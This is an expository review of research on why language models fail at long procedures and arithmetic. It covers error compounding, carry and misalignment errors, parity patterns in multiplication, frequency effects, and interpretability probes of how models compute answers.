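Real programs involve loops, text and data structures as well as sums. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used nothing but arithmetic. Each of their procedures starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values to make a new one. With S1 = 8 and S2 = 7, one procedure reads

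S3 = S1 + S2
S4 = S3 − S2
S5 = S4 − S2
S6 = S4 − S2
S7 = S2 + S5

and the answer is S7, which is 8. The procedures have between 5 and 95 steps. Panda and colleagues gave 55,000 of them to 15 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion, and graded the first answer each model wrote. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

Accuracy was also about 24 points lower when a step could use values from up to seven steps earlier than when it used only the most recent ones. These distance labels may not be exact, since the procedure above is labeled as reaching back two steps but makes S7 from S2.

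Many outputs failed for reasons other than arithmetic errors. As the procedure grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with any readable answer dropped by about 25 percentage points, which could account for more than half of the 43-point fall in accuracy. Models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 points. After giving a wrong answer, a model almost never went on to give a right one.

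Panda and colleagues conclude that models increasingly fail to complete long procedures, but their prompt may have caused some of these failures. It included an instruction to show every intermediate step and another that "the output must contain only the tagged answer", so a model that skipped the steps was still following one of them. The software that counted steps searched for the word "Step" followed by a number, so it would have missed steps written in another format.

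The outputs for the five-step procedure show that a model's first answer can be wrong even when it can carry out the steps correctly. Olmo-3-7B first wrote 42, the number the prompt uses to illustrate the answer format, but elsewhere it worked through every step and got 8. Mistral-7B wrote 12, worked through the steps correctly to get 8, and then gave 12 again. Its mistake came from settling on an answer before doing any arithmetic.

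The steps also got harder as the procedures got longer. Repeated multiplication produced answers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and the models had to match the reference to three decimal places. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on procedures that only added or only subtracted than on those that only multiplied or only divided.

### Do small errors compound?

A common explanation for such declines is that small errors compound, as in the earlier example of a calculation with 50 steps. With a constant chance p of getting each step right, n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. The 63% accuracy at 5 steps gives

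p = 0.63^(1/5) ≈ 0.91

and the prediction for 95 steps is then

p⁹⁵ = 0.63¹⁹ ≈ 0.00015

or about one success in 6,500. The models actually succeeded one time in five. Working backwards from the 20% at 95 steps gives p ≈ 0.983, which predicts 92% at 5 steps instead of 63%. No constant error rate fits both averages.

That does not rule out a constant error rate for each model. Suppose that ten of the 15 models get each step right with probability 0.9875 and the other five always fail. The average accuracy is then

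(10/15) × 0.9875⁵ ≈ 0.63 at 5 steps
(10/15) × 0.9875⁹⁵ ≈ 0.20 at 95 steps

which matches both figures, even though every model has a constant error rate. The weak models pull down the average at 5 steps, but they have nothing left to lose at 95. The real models were about this unequal. Over the whole benchmark, Mistral-7B scored 1.5% and Olmo-3-7B 2.0%, while gpt-oss-120b scored 60.0%. The same thing happens within one model's average, because easy additions survive long procedures that difficult multiplications do not. Testing the explanation properly requires one model and one kind of step.

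Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, came closer to this. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. There was nothing to plan. If the error rate is constant, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistakes is

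H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors lasts for about ten times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that a barely visible improvement on short tests can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of the runs. The first step is easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to copy a number. An accuracy of about 95% on each later step would be low enough to produce this result.

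Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors make later ones more likely. The more wrong totals they inserted into the record of earlier turns, the less often models did the hundredth step correctly, even when judged only on whether they added the new number properly to the previous total. Very large models were almost perfect at that step when the record was clean but still got worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were not affected. The steps are therefore not independent, but this effect cannot explain a model's first mistake, which is enough to make the final total wrong if it isn't corrected.

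### Different ways for errors to build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on one task at a time, usually with 200 attempts at each length. In one task the models had to apply the rule

C_new = A × C + B

over and over, with new values of A and B each time. The researchers chose the numbers so that C always stayed between −9 and 9. Longer chains therefore had more steps but not bigger numbers, which avoids the problem with Panda and colleagues' multiplications.

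A constant, independent error rate did not fit their results well. They proposed instead that small inaccuracies accumulate in the network's *attention*, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. The output stays correct until the total inaccuracy crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, which roughly counts the wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to

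accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares it with a constant error rate, with both set to give 63% at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 300 | 25% | 11% |

Under this formula, a model looks completely reliable on short tasks and then gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. This pattern matters for a dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models solved it with five or six disks but almost always failed with more, and some researchers took this as a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli put an explicit rule for choosing each move in the prompt, so the models had nothing to work out. They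 also shuffled the disks' labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell in the same way, along the curve that the formula predicts.

The good fit is better evidence about the shape of the decline than about its cause, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many curves and the researchers did not measure the noise inside the networks. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary long additions.

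Errors can also cluster at particular steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They supplied the current position and asked for one move at a time, so a long record could not confuse the model. Most steps had an error rate near zero, but on the larger puzzles o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Other models had trouble with largely different steps. The chance of finishing is still the product of the chances of getting each step right, but it depends mostly on the hard steps. If a model gets one step right only 10% of the time, it cannot finish more than 10% of its runs.

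This affects how well errors can be corrected. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each call to the model produced one move. For every move, their software kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote picks the right move with probability

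pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a model working alone would probably fail within about the first hundred moves. Voting with k = 4 reduces the error rate to about one in 100 million moves, which gives the whole solution a 99% chance of having no errors.

Voting only helps if the right answer is the most common one. When Pushkin and Abbé used voting with o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, the success rate was 76% for n = 11 but 16% for n = 12, because the model kept voting for the same wrong moves. When they had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, it solved 76% of puzzles with n = 13. Software kept track of the position in all these systems, so the results show how reliably a model can carry out single steps, not how well it manages a long procedure by itself.

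### Explaining a procedure and following it

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, draws a much stronger conclusion from failures of execution. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explained that one lines up the decimal points and compares the digits from left to right. The argument runs roughly as follows:

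1. Language models can correctly explain how to carry out a procedure.
2. The same models cannot reliably carry it out.
3. Explaining and executing are therefore separate abilities, and nothing in the network makes the explanation guide the execution.
4. This separation comes from the networks' design and from training them to predict the next token, so larger models, more data and better prompts will not remove it.

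Zhang gives three reasons for blaming the design and the training. A network's representation of a number mixes all the ways people use it, so the network represents 9.11 partly as a date or a software version. Attention can bring the right numbers together but cannot produce a new value. The *feed-forward layers*, which process each token's vector separately, have to do that, and Zhang argues that they can only approximate exact arithmetic. Finally, training treats both explanations and calculations as text to predict.

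Models can explain procedures well, but this is weak evidence that they understand them. The method for comparing decimals appears in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it without being able to use it. Zhang defines comprehension as the ability to give a correct explanation. Under this definition, the gap between comprehension and competence is less surprising, because one good text is enough to explain a procedure, while executing it requires a new result for every set of numbers.

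Whether a model carries out a procedure correctly depends heavily on the model and on whether it writes out the steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six when they had to answer without written reasoning.

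A sum is a fairly easy test of long execution, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues also tested models on multiplying a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, which is thought to be harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply substantially longer chains with it.

Zhang limits the claim to models without tools or extended reasoning, and describes written reasoning as a workaround rather than a fix. But the same network writes those steps, and it could not follow a list of 2,176 words and add up the right numbers if it had no way to make instructions guide its calculations. Claude Sonnet 4 compared 9.9 and 9.11 correctly when it used them as the worked example in its explanation. In that case, writing out the procedure seems to have helped the model follow it.

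A training experiment gives some support to the inference that explaining and executing are separate abilities. Chen, Bucur and colleagues report that Meta added records of running Python programs to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, which raised its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, however, the model scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 18.6% without the records. A model can therefore get much better at executing programs without getting better at programming. The experiment also counts against a fixed limit on execution, because changing the training data removed about half of the CRUXEval errors without any change to the network's design.

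Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, also tried to improve execution through training. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the separate operations of long multiplication, such as multiplying two digits, adding the carry and joining a digit to the result. They then trained it to combine these operations in full written solutions. For 5,847 × 2, the model has to write that 7 × 2 is 14, put down the 4, carry the 1 and go on to the next digit. These written steps both explain the calculation and carry it out. They report a significant improvement in the model's ability to execute the algorithm and apply it to new numbers.

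A model can execute a procedure unreliably without having separate abilities for explaining and executing it. In Raju and Netrapalli's account, a single process with a little noise would get short calculations right but make errors in long ones. Zhang also plots a network's internal states, and those for explaining lie apart from those for executing. However, the plotting method reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances, as Zhang acknowledges. An explanation and a bare calculation are also very different texts, so the network's internal states would probably differ even if it used the same knowledge for both.

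The argument about feed-forward layers is even weaker when a model can write out its steps than when it must answer directly. A layer that only approximates addition over all possible numbers can still add single digits exactly, and each step of long addition requires only that.

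## What the wrong numbers show about how they were produced

Wrong answers can help show how a model produces numbers, because different methods fail in different ways. The correct answer to 47 × 38 is 1,786. Someone guessing might write 1,800, a common round number of about the right size. A pupil who uses long multiplication but forgets to carry the 5 from 7 × 8 = 56 would write 1,736.

If a language model guesses plausible numbers, its wrong answers should be about the right size, and it should do better with common numbers than with rare ones. If it runs a faulty algorithm, its errors should cluster at steps that are easy to get wrong, such as carries, and how common the numbers are should not matter. The size of an error is a poor test because both hypotheses predict small errors. For example, 1,800 and 1,736 are both within 3% of the correct product.

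### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in long additions. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." As the numbers got longer, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run Python. Most models were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

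Some wrong answers were *misaligned*, meaning that the model seemed to add the right digits in the wrong columns. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. If the second number slips one place to the right, the calculation becomes

5555550 + 123456 = 5679006

Bie and colleagues call an answer misaligned if its first six digits match those of a shifted sum like this one, with a shift of up to ten places in either direction. Here, any answer beginning with 567900 would count.

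A misaligned answer is hard to explain as a plausible guess. The number 5,679,006 is more than eight times too large, yet every digit is right for the shifted sum. Bie and colleagues calculate that a random answer would match one of the 20 possible shifted sums only about 0.002% of the time. That figure makes the test look a little stricter than it is, because wrong answers are not random. With a shift of six places or more, the shifted sum usually begins with six digits copied from one of the two numbers, so a model that started by copying that number could count as misaligning it. But the most common shifts were one and three places, and matching those sums requires some addition.

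In a *close-carry error*, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. These totals include any carry from the column to the right. In the same sum, the hundreds column adds up to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so a model that misses this carry gives an answer beginning 678 instead of 679. The thousands column adds up to 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, so a model that wrongly carries from it gives an answer beginning 68.

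Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit in each answer. About a fifth of all columns add up to 9 or 10, and after each of these only one of the nine possible wrong digits would be a close-carry error. A random wrong digit would therefore be a close-carry error about 2% of the time.

Misalignment and close-carry errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For the other three models without Python, the share ranges from 55.6% to 77.5%. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

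Close-carry errors are consistent with a faulty algorithm, but probably not the one taught in school. A pupil who starts from the units knows each carry before needing it, so a column total of 10 is no harder than a total of 14. Totals near 10 are a particular problem for a solver that writes the first digit first, because it has to anticipate the carries.

### Independent slips and the effect of tokens

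Bie and colleagues apply the constant, independent error rate from the previous section to close carries. If each of the n close carries in a sum goes wrong with probability p, the model's chance of getting the whole sum right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Numbers with 75 digits typically produce 15 close carries. With p = 0.05, the chance of a right answer is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

To test this, they took sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each language model to match its overall error rate. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. The formula gives a probability of p(1 − p)ⁱ that this count is exactly i. The results often matched the formula closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry. Since they chose p to fit the overall error rate, only the positions of the first mistakes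 test the idea.

A single misalignment can ruin the whole answer, whereas in Raju and Netrapalli's formula, errors come from small inaccuracies that accumulate. This difference may be why the formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on long additions.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens also seems to affect misalignment. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. GPT-4o groups digits the same way, and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to. These two models most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a full token. The Gemini models and Gemma 3 27B split numbers into single digits and usually shifted them by one place.

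Mixed token lengths cannot be the only cause, because models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall. When they misaligned numbers, all the models except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the second number to the right, as if the first were longer. Bie and colleagues suggest they do this because people usually write the longer number first.

### Had the models reasoned before answering?

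Whether the models had to anticipate carries depends on whether they reasoned first. Bie and colleagues call the models they tested frontier reasoning models but do not report how much reasoning they allowed. Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking* says that users cannot turn off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro and that the model adjusts the amount by default. Gemini could therefore reason when it made its mistakes, though it may have done very little on a request for "just the answer". It is unclear whether GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made their errors in a direct answer or in hidden reasoning.

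All three models date from 2025, and later tests provide more information about accuracy than about types of error. In July 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reported that, without reasoning, most models could multiply three-digit numbers correctly over 90% of the time, but frontier models could not multiply five-digit numbers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so the models could not have scored this high by guessing from a few familiar products.

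*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tests addition with extended reasoning turned off. Qwen3-32B, an older model, correctly added 26% of random pairs of 35-digit numbers when it wrote the result directly, and 14% when it wrote an ordinary chain of thought. It could not have seen these sums in training, and the chance of guessing even one is negligible.

A third prompt had the model repeatedly remove the last digit from each number, add the two digits and record the carry. This raised the score to 39%. Qwen3-32B removed the digits correctly in more than 99.9% of these steps, a rate at which it would complete 35 steps without a removal error about 97% of the time. Most of its failures must therefore have come from other parts of the procedure, such as adding the digits or updating the written result. The same prompt rarely helped the other models in the study, so instructing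 a model to add digit by digit does not reliably fix addition.

### Carries as noisy estimates

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why borderline carries go wrong. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and told it to write only the result. At the digit position they examined most closely, 93% of the model's wrong digits were off by one.

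Their explanation uses a quantity called the *carry potential*, Φ, which measures how much the digits to the right contribute to a column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the digits to the right of the hundreds column form 23, 92 and 36, which add up to 151. That is 1.51 hundreds, so Φ = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1.

According to Wen and colleagues, the model approximates this carry by estimating Φ with some random noise and then rounding the estimate down to a whole number, a step called *quantisation*. A small error doesn't change the result when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 1.98, the same error could push the estimate past 2 and make the next digit one too large.

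Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let δ be the part of Φ after the decimal point. The chance of a wrong carry is then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is greater than z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number, and the second covers those that reach the next one. Wen and colleagues found that σ = 0.05 fitted sums of three numbers best, while sums of five needed σ = 0.25. The formula then gives these error rates:

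| Carry potential | Adding three numbers | Adding five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | almost 0% | 5% |
| 1.90 | 2% | 34% |
| 1.98 | 34% | 47% |
| 2.05 | 16% | 42% |

The measured error rates for three numbers had the same general pattern, peaking near whole numbers and staying low between them. The formula accounted for about 80% of the variation, and for at least 70% in similar tests of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. These fits include only off-by-one errors. Wen and colleagues also found signs of the carry potential in the network's internal states.

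This account predicts trouble at the close carries that Bie and colleagues studied. When two numbers are added, a column total of 9 puts the carry potential of the next column to the left between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1. In 555555 + 123456, for example, the carry potential is 1.011 for the thousands column and 0.9011 for the ten-thousands column. With σ = 0.05, the chance of a wrong carry is about 41% for the thousands column and 2% for the ten-thousands column, whereas Bie and colleagues' formula treats both as equally risky.

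Error peaks near whole numbers do not prove that noise is the cause, because a model that looks only one column ahead would also have trouble with many borderline carries. The sum 249 + 349 could help separate the two explanations. Its tens digits add up to 8 and the units can contribute at most 1, so looking one column ahead from the hundreds is enough to rule out a carry. The carry potential is 0.98, so noise with σ = 0.05 would produce a wrong hundreds digit about a third of the time.

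### Multiplication errors that keep the right parity

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether noisy carries also explain mistakes in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, from one-digit products to three-digit times four-digit numbers. The prompt contained only the calculation and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, so they had to answer directly.

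When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. An error that small could come from a good guess or from a calculation that gets one of the later digits wrong. For example, 47 × 38 is 1,786, and getting only the tens digit wrong could give 1,766, which is 1.1% too low.

In that made-up answer, the wrong tens digit, 6, is even, like the correct digit, 8. Of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong in the study, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). Only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one, so wrong digits chosen at random would match 44.4% of the time.

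Noisy carries cannot explain this. Changing a digit by one always changes its parity, so at most 7.3% of the wrong tens digits can be off by one. Bolton and colleagues also fitted Wen and colleagues' formula to the model's errors on products of two-digit numbers. It fit worse than a flat line at the average error rate, and the errors did not cluster around whole-number carry potentials.

They suggest the reason is that multiplication combines several partial products. When three numbers are added, the carry potential is always below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 9 × 9 twice, plus 8 carried from the units, for a total of 170, so the carry potential for the next column is about 17.

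Forgotten carries don't explain the pattern either. In a product of two-digit numbers, the tens column receives its only carry from the product of the units digits. There are 58 ordered pairs of digits whose product is 10 or more, and the carry is even for only 26 of them. A model that forgot this carry would therefore get the parity of the tens digit right in about 45% of cases, almost the same as with random errors.

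A partial calculation could explain it. A solver needs the last two digits of each number to find the exact tens digit of a product, but it can find the last digit and whether the tens digit is even or odd from each number's remainder when divided by 20. For 47 × 38, the remainders are 7 and 18. Their product is 126, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 20, so the answer must end in 6 and have an even tens digit. A model that combined this information with a good estimate of the product's size could easily write 1,766. Anthropic found a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku's additions, with one path for the rough size and another for the last digit.

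This is only a possible explanation, and it is less convincing for the hundreds column. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two three-digit numbers, 91% of its wrong hundreds digits also had the right parity. The model would need remainders after division by 200 to get those parities in the same way. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of the errors, respectively, were off by one. Noisy carries may therefore matter more there, although those columns contained few errors.

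The parity effect also varies a lot between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The Llama and Gemma models showed no effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models may be too inaccurate for it to appear, but the effect was strong in Qwen3.5-2B's products of three-digit numbers, only 26.5% of which were correct. The way the models split numbers into tokens doesn't explain the difference. Gemma reads one digit at a time, as the Qwen models do, and Llama showed no effect even when the researchers put spaces between the digits. The result is evidence about how some small Qwen models multiply, and may not apply to language models in general.

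### Common numbers and familiar formulas

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that models did better with numbers more common in their training text. They studied GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training text is public, and counted how often each number appeared there. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 35.9% right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points.

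These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of familiarity. The most common numbers are likely to include small ones such as 2 and 3, which are easier to multiply by any method. Comparing 23 with 24 is fairer because they are almost the same size. Accuracy was over 20 points higher for 24, the more common number. Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the differences.

The model could also apply a simple rule equally well to common and rare numbers. Converting decades into years only requires appending a zero, and after eight examples the model did this correctly 99.6% of the time.

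McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found a similar effect with formulas. They asked GPT-4 for direct answers to two types of calculation of equal difficulty. It got 33% right when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none right when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, a formula with no common use. For an input of 328, it correctly gave 622.4 with the first formula but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the second.

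McCoy and colleagues also tested inputs chosen to give the same answers for both formulas. GPT-4 scored 44% on the Fahrenheit formula and still 0% on the other, which ruled out the possibility that it did better on the Fahrenheit formula only because the answers were more common numbers. Its ability to convert temperatures was therefore not a general skill of multiplying by a fraction and adding a number.

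They also explain why a model might prefer common answers even when only one is correct. A rule of probability, Bayes' rule, says that

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

where the last term is how common the answer is in general. If the model knew exactly which answers fitted the question, the first term on the right would rule out all the wrong ones. If it is uncertain, several answers remain possible, and the last term favours the most common. In one of their examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in ordinary text.

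By this account, a model could both calculate and guess, first narrowing the possible answers by calculating and then favouring the most familiar of those that remain.

Reasoning before the answer appears to reduce the effect of familiarity, at least for formulas. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model did about equally well on both formulas and used almost the same number of reasoning tokens for each. However, its scores may have been too high for a difference to show. In a word-sorting task, a gap between the common and rare versions appeared only when the researchers made the task harder, and they did not try harder formulas.

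The model was still better at producing likely answers than unlikely ones. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, which is a text task rather than an arithmetic one, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (August 2026) still describes the frequency of numbers in training data as a stronger influence on arithmetic than model size, but the evidence it cites for this dates from 2023.

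Frequency in the training data also cannot explain which long additions fail. Nearly all random 40-digit numbers are equally rare there, yet the models' mistakes on such sums cluster at borderline carries and shifted columns.

### Errors that fit neither hypothesis

The clearest case is the parity errors, in which the tens digit is wrong but has the right parity. Guessing would not explain this pattern, and no step in long multiplication would produce it. The errors look more like the result of a calculation that finds some properties of the answer but not the answer itself.

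Misaligned sums are closer to what a faulty algorithm would produce, since the model adds correctly after putting the digits in the wrong places. But the algorithm doesn't explain why some models usually shift a number by exactly one three-digit token, which seems to result from how the network reads numbers.

Some models also produced *runaway* answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits. These are neither plausible guesses nor simple slips in adding a column. The two kinds of addition error that Bie and colleagues identify also leave 37% of GPT-5's mistakes and 44% of Gemma 3 27B's unexplained.

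Changing only the format gives further evidence against a general algorithm. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a model from different stages of training. When the first version had to write the digits of its answers starting from the units, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7%, even though this order should make carrying easier. The fall does not measure calculation alone, because the model may have found some of the right answers and then failed to write them backwards.

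In a separate test, the researchers put a vertical bar between the digits of the numbers in the question, and the same version's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 62.5%. The bars do not change the calculation, so whatever procedure the model has learned depends partly on numbers being written in their usual form.

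## What the model computes internally before it writes a number

Wrong answers are only indirect evidence of how a model calculates. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record the numbers inside the network as it runs and alter them to see whether the answer changes. Cheng and colleagues did this to check whether a model, when asked for an amount, works out the operation first, even if it never writes an equation.

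Suppose Emma finds 5 seashells at the beach and 3 more the next day. A model that answers directly has to get from these words to "8" in one forward pass. For each token in the problem, the network keeps a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, and every layer adds to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The network predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, so the information that determines the answer has to reach that position before the final layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

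### Following one problem through the layers

After the final layer, the network compares the last hidden state with a learned vector for each token it could write. Each comparison gives a score called a *logit*, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. *Logit attribution* makes the same comparison partway through the network:

logit(t) = w_t · h

Here w_t is the vector for token t, and h is the hidden state after some layer, rescaled to a standard size. If the logit for "+" jumps at one layer, that layer has probably added information about addition.

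Cheng and colleagues tracked these logits in Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, on simple word problems with numbers up to 50. Signs of the operation, such as higher logits for "+" and "add", appeared at the last position around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers reached that position around layers 15 and 16. The calculation began around layer 18, mostly in the feed-forward layers. Two Qwen2.5 models went through the same stages in the same order. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the operation appeared around layers 18 to 20 and the calculation began around layer 22 or 23.

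A logit can show that a hidden state contains some information without showing that the network uses it. *Activation patching* tests this by copying a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose that in another version of the problem, Emma finds 5 seashells and the tide washes away 3, so the answer is 2. The researchers run the model on this subtraction problem but replace one hidden state with the matching state from the addition problem. Let LD be the logit of 8 minus the logit of 2. The effect of the patch is

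e = (LD_patched − LD_subtraction) / (LD_addition − LD_subtraction)

If LD is 4 for the addition problem, −4 for the subtraction problem and 2 after the patch, then e = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The copied state has restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs.

For pairs like this, with the same numbers but different operations, the effect began to rise around layer 13. Cheng and colleagues also used pairs with the same operation but different numbers, such as 5 + 3 and 11 + 7. For these, the effect rose at layers 15 and 16, and the effect of patching only the feed-forward output peaked at layer 18. Both results match the stages that logit attribution had suggested.

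The formula compares only two answers, so it would not detect a third that ranked above both. A high value shows that something in the copied state can change the answer, but not which part.

### Moving an operation into another problem

Cheng and colleagues next copied states between problems that differed in both the operation and the numbers, such as 5 + 3 and 11 − 7. If a state from the 5 + 3 problem contains the operation but not yet the numbers, copying it into the 11 − 7 problem should make the model add 11 and 7 and get 18, which is not the answer to either problem.

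Copying the state began to raise the probability of 18 at layer 13, and that probability peaked at layer 14. From layer 15, the copied state also contained the 5 and the 3, so 18 became less likely and 8 more likely. By layer 18, the model was almost certain to write 8.

The operation could even come from a problem with no numbers. If Emma finds x seashells and the tide washes away y, the model should write x − y, which begins with "x". When Cheng and colleagues copied states from subtraction problems like this into a 5 + 3 problem, the model's preferred answer changed from 8 to 2 because it applied the copied subtraction to the 5 and the 3. The effect was almost the same whether the two stories were nearly identical or unrelated, and multiplication and division transferred in the same way.

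This is strong evidence that Llama-3 8B selects an operation before it calculates, and that it represents the operation in much the same way whatever the story or the numbers. It is much weaker evidence about the longer GSM8K problems in Cheng and colleagues' behavioural tests, because the patching problems took only one or two steps. The researchers examined the two-operation problems only in the Qwen models, because Llama-3 8B answered so few of them correctly. A representation of "subtract" is also much simpler than an expression like (z − u·y)/(x + y), and nobody has shown that these models form such an expression before they answer.

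The experiments also don't show how the model chose the operation. It may have understood what happened to the seashells or relied on a phrase such as "washes away", as Patel and colleagues' solver relied on "every". Problems with irrelevant numbers or misleading verbs would help distinguish these possibilities. Some of the test problems were faulty. One published example is labelled as addition, but it involves finding how much storage space remains after a person saves some photos. A few such mistakes would make the results less clear, but they could not produce the consistent pattern across layers.

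### Many partial rules

The calculation starts around layer 18, but that does not explain how the network gets 8 from 5 and 3. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B does bare calculations such as 226 − 68. The model reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it writes the full answer, 158, in a single forward pass.

They first trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from the hidden states. The probes found the answer only at the last position and only from about layer 16 onward, close to where Cheng and colleagues place the calculation.

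They then examined individual *neurons*. Each feed-forward layer has thousands of them. A neuron becomes active when the hidden state contains a certain pattern, and it can then raise the logits of particular tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. One was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number.

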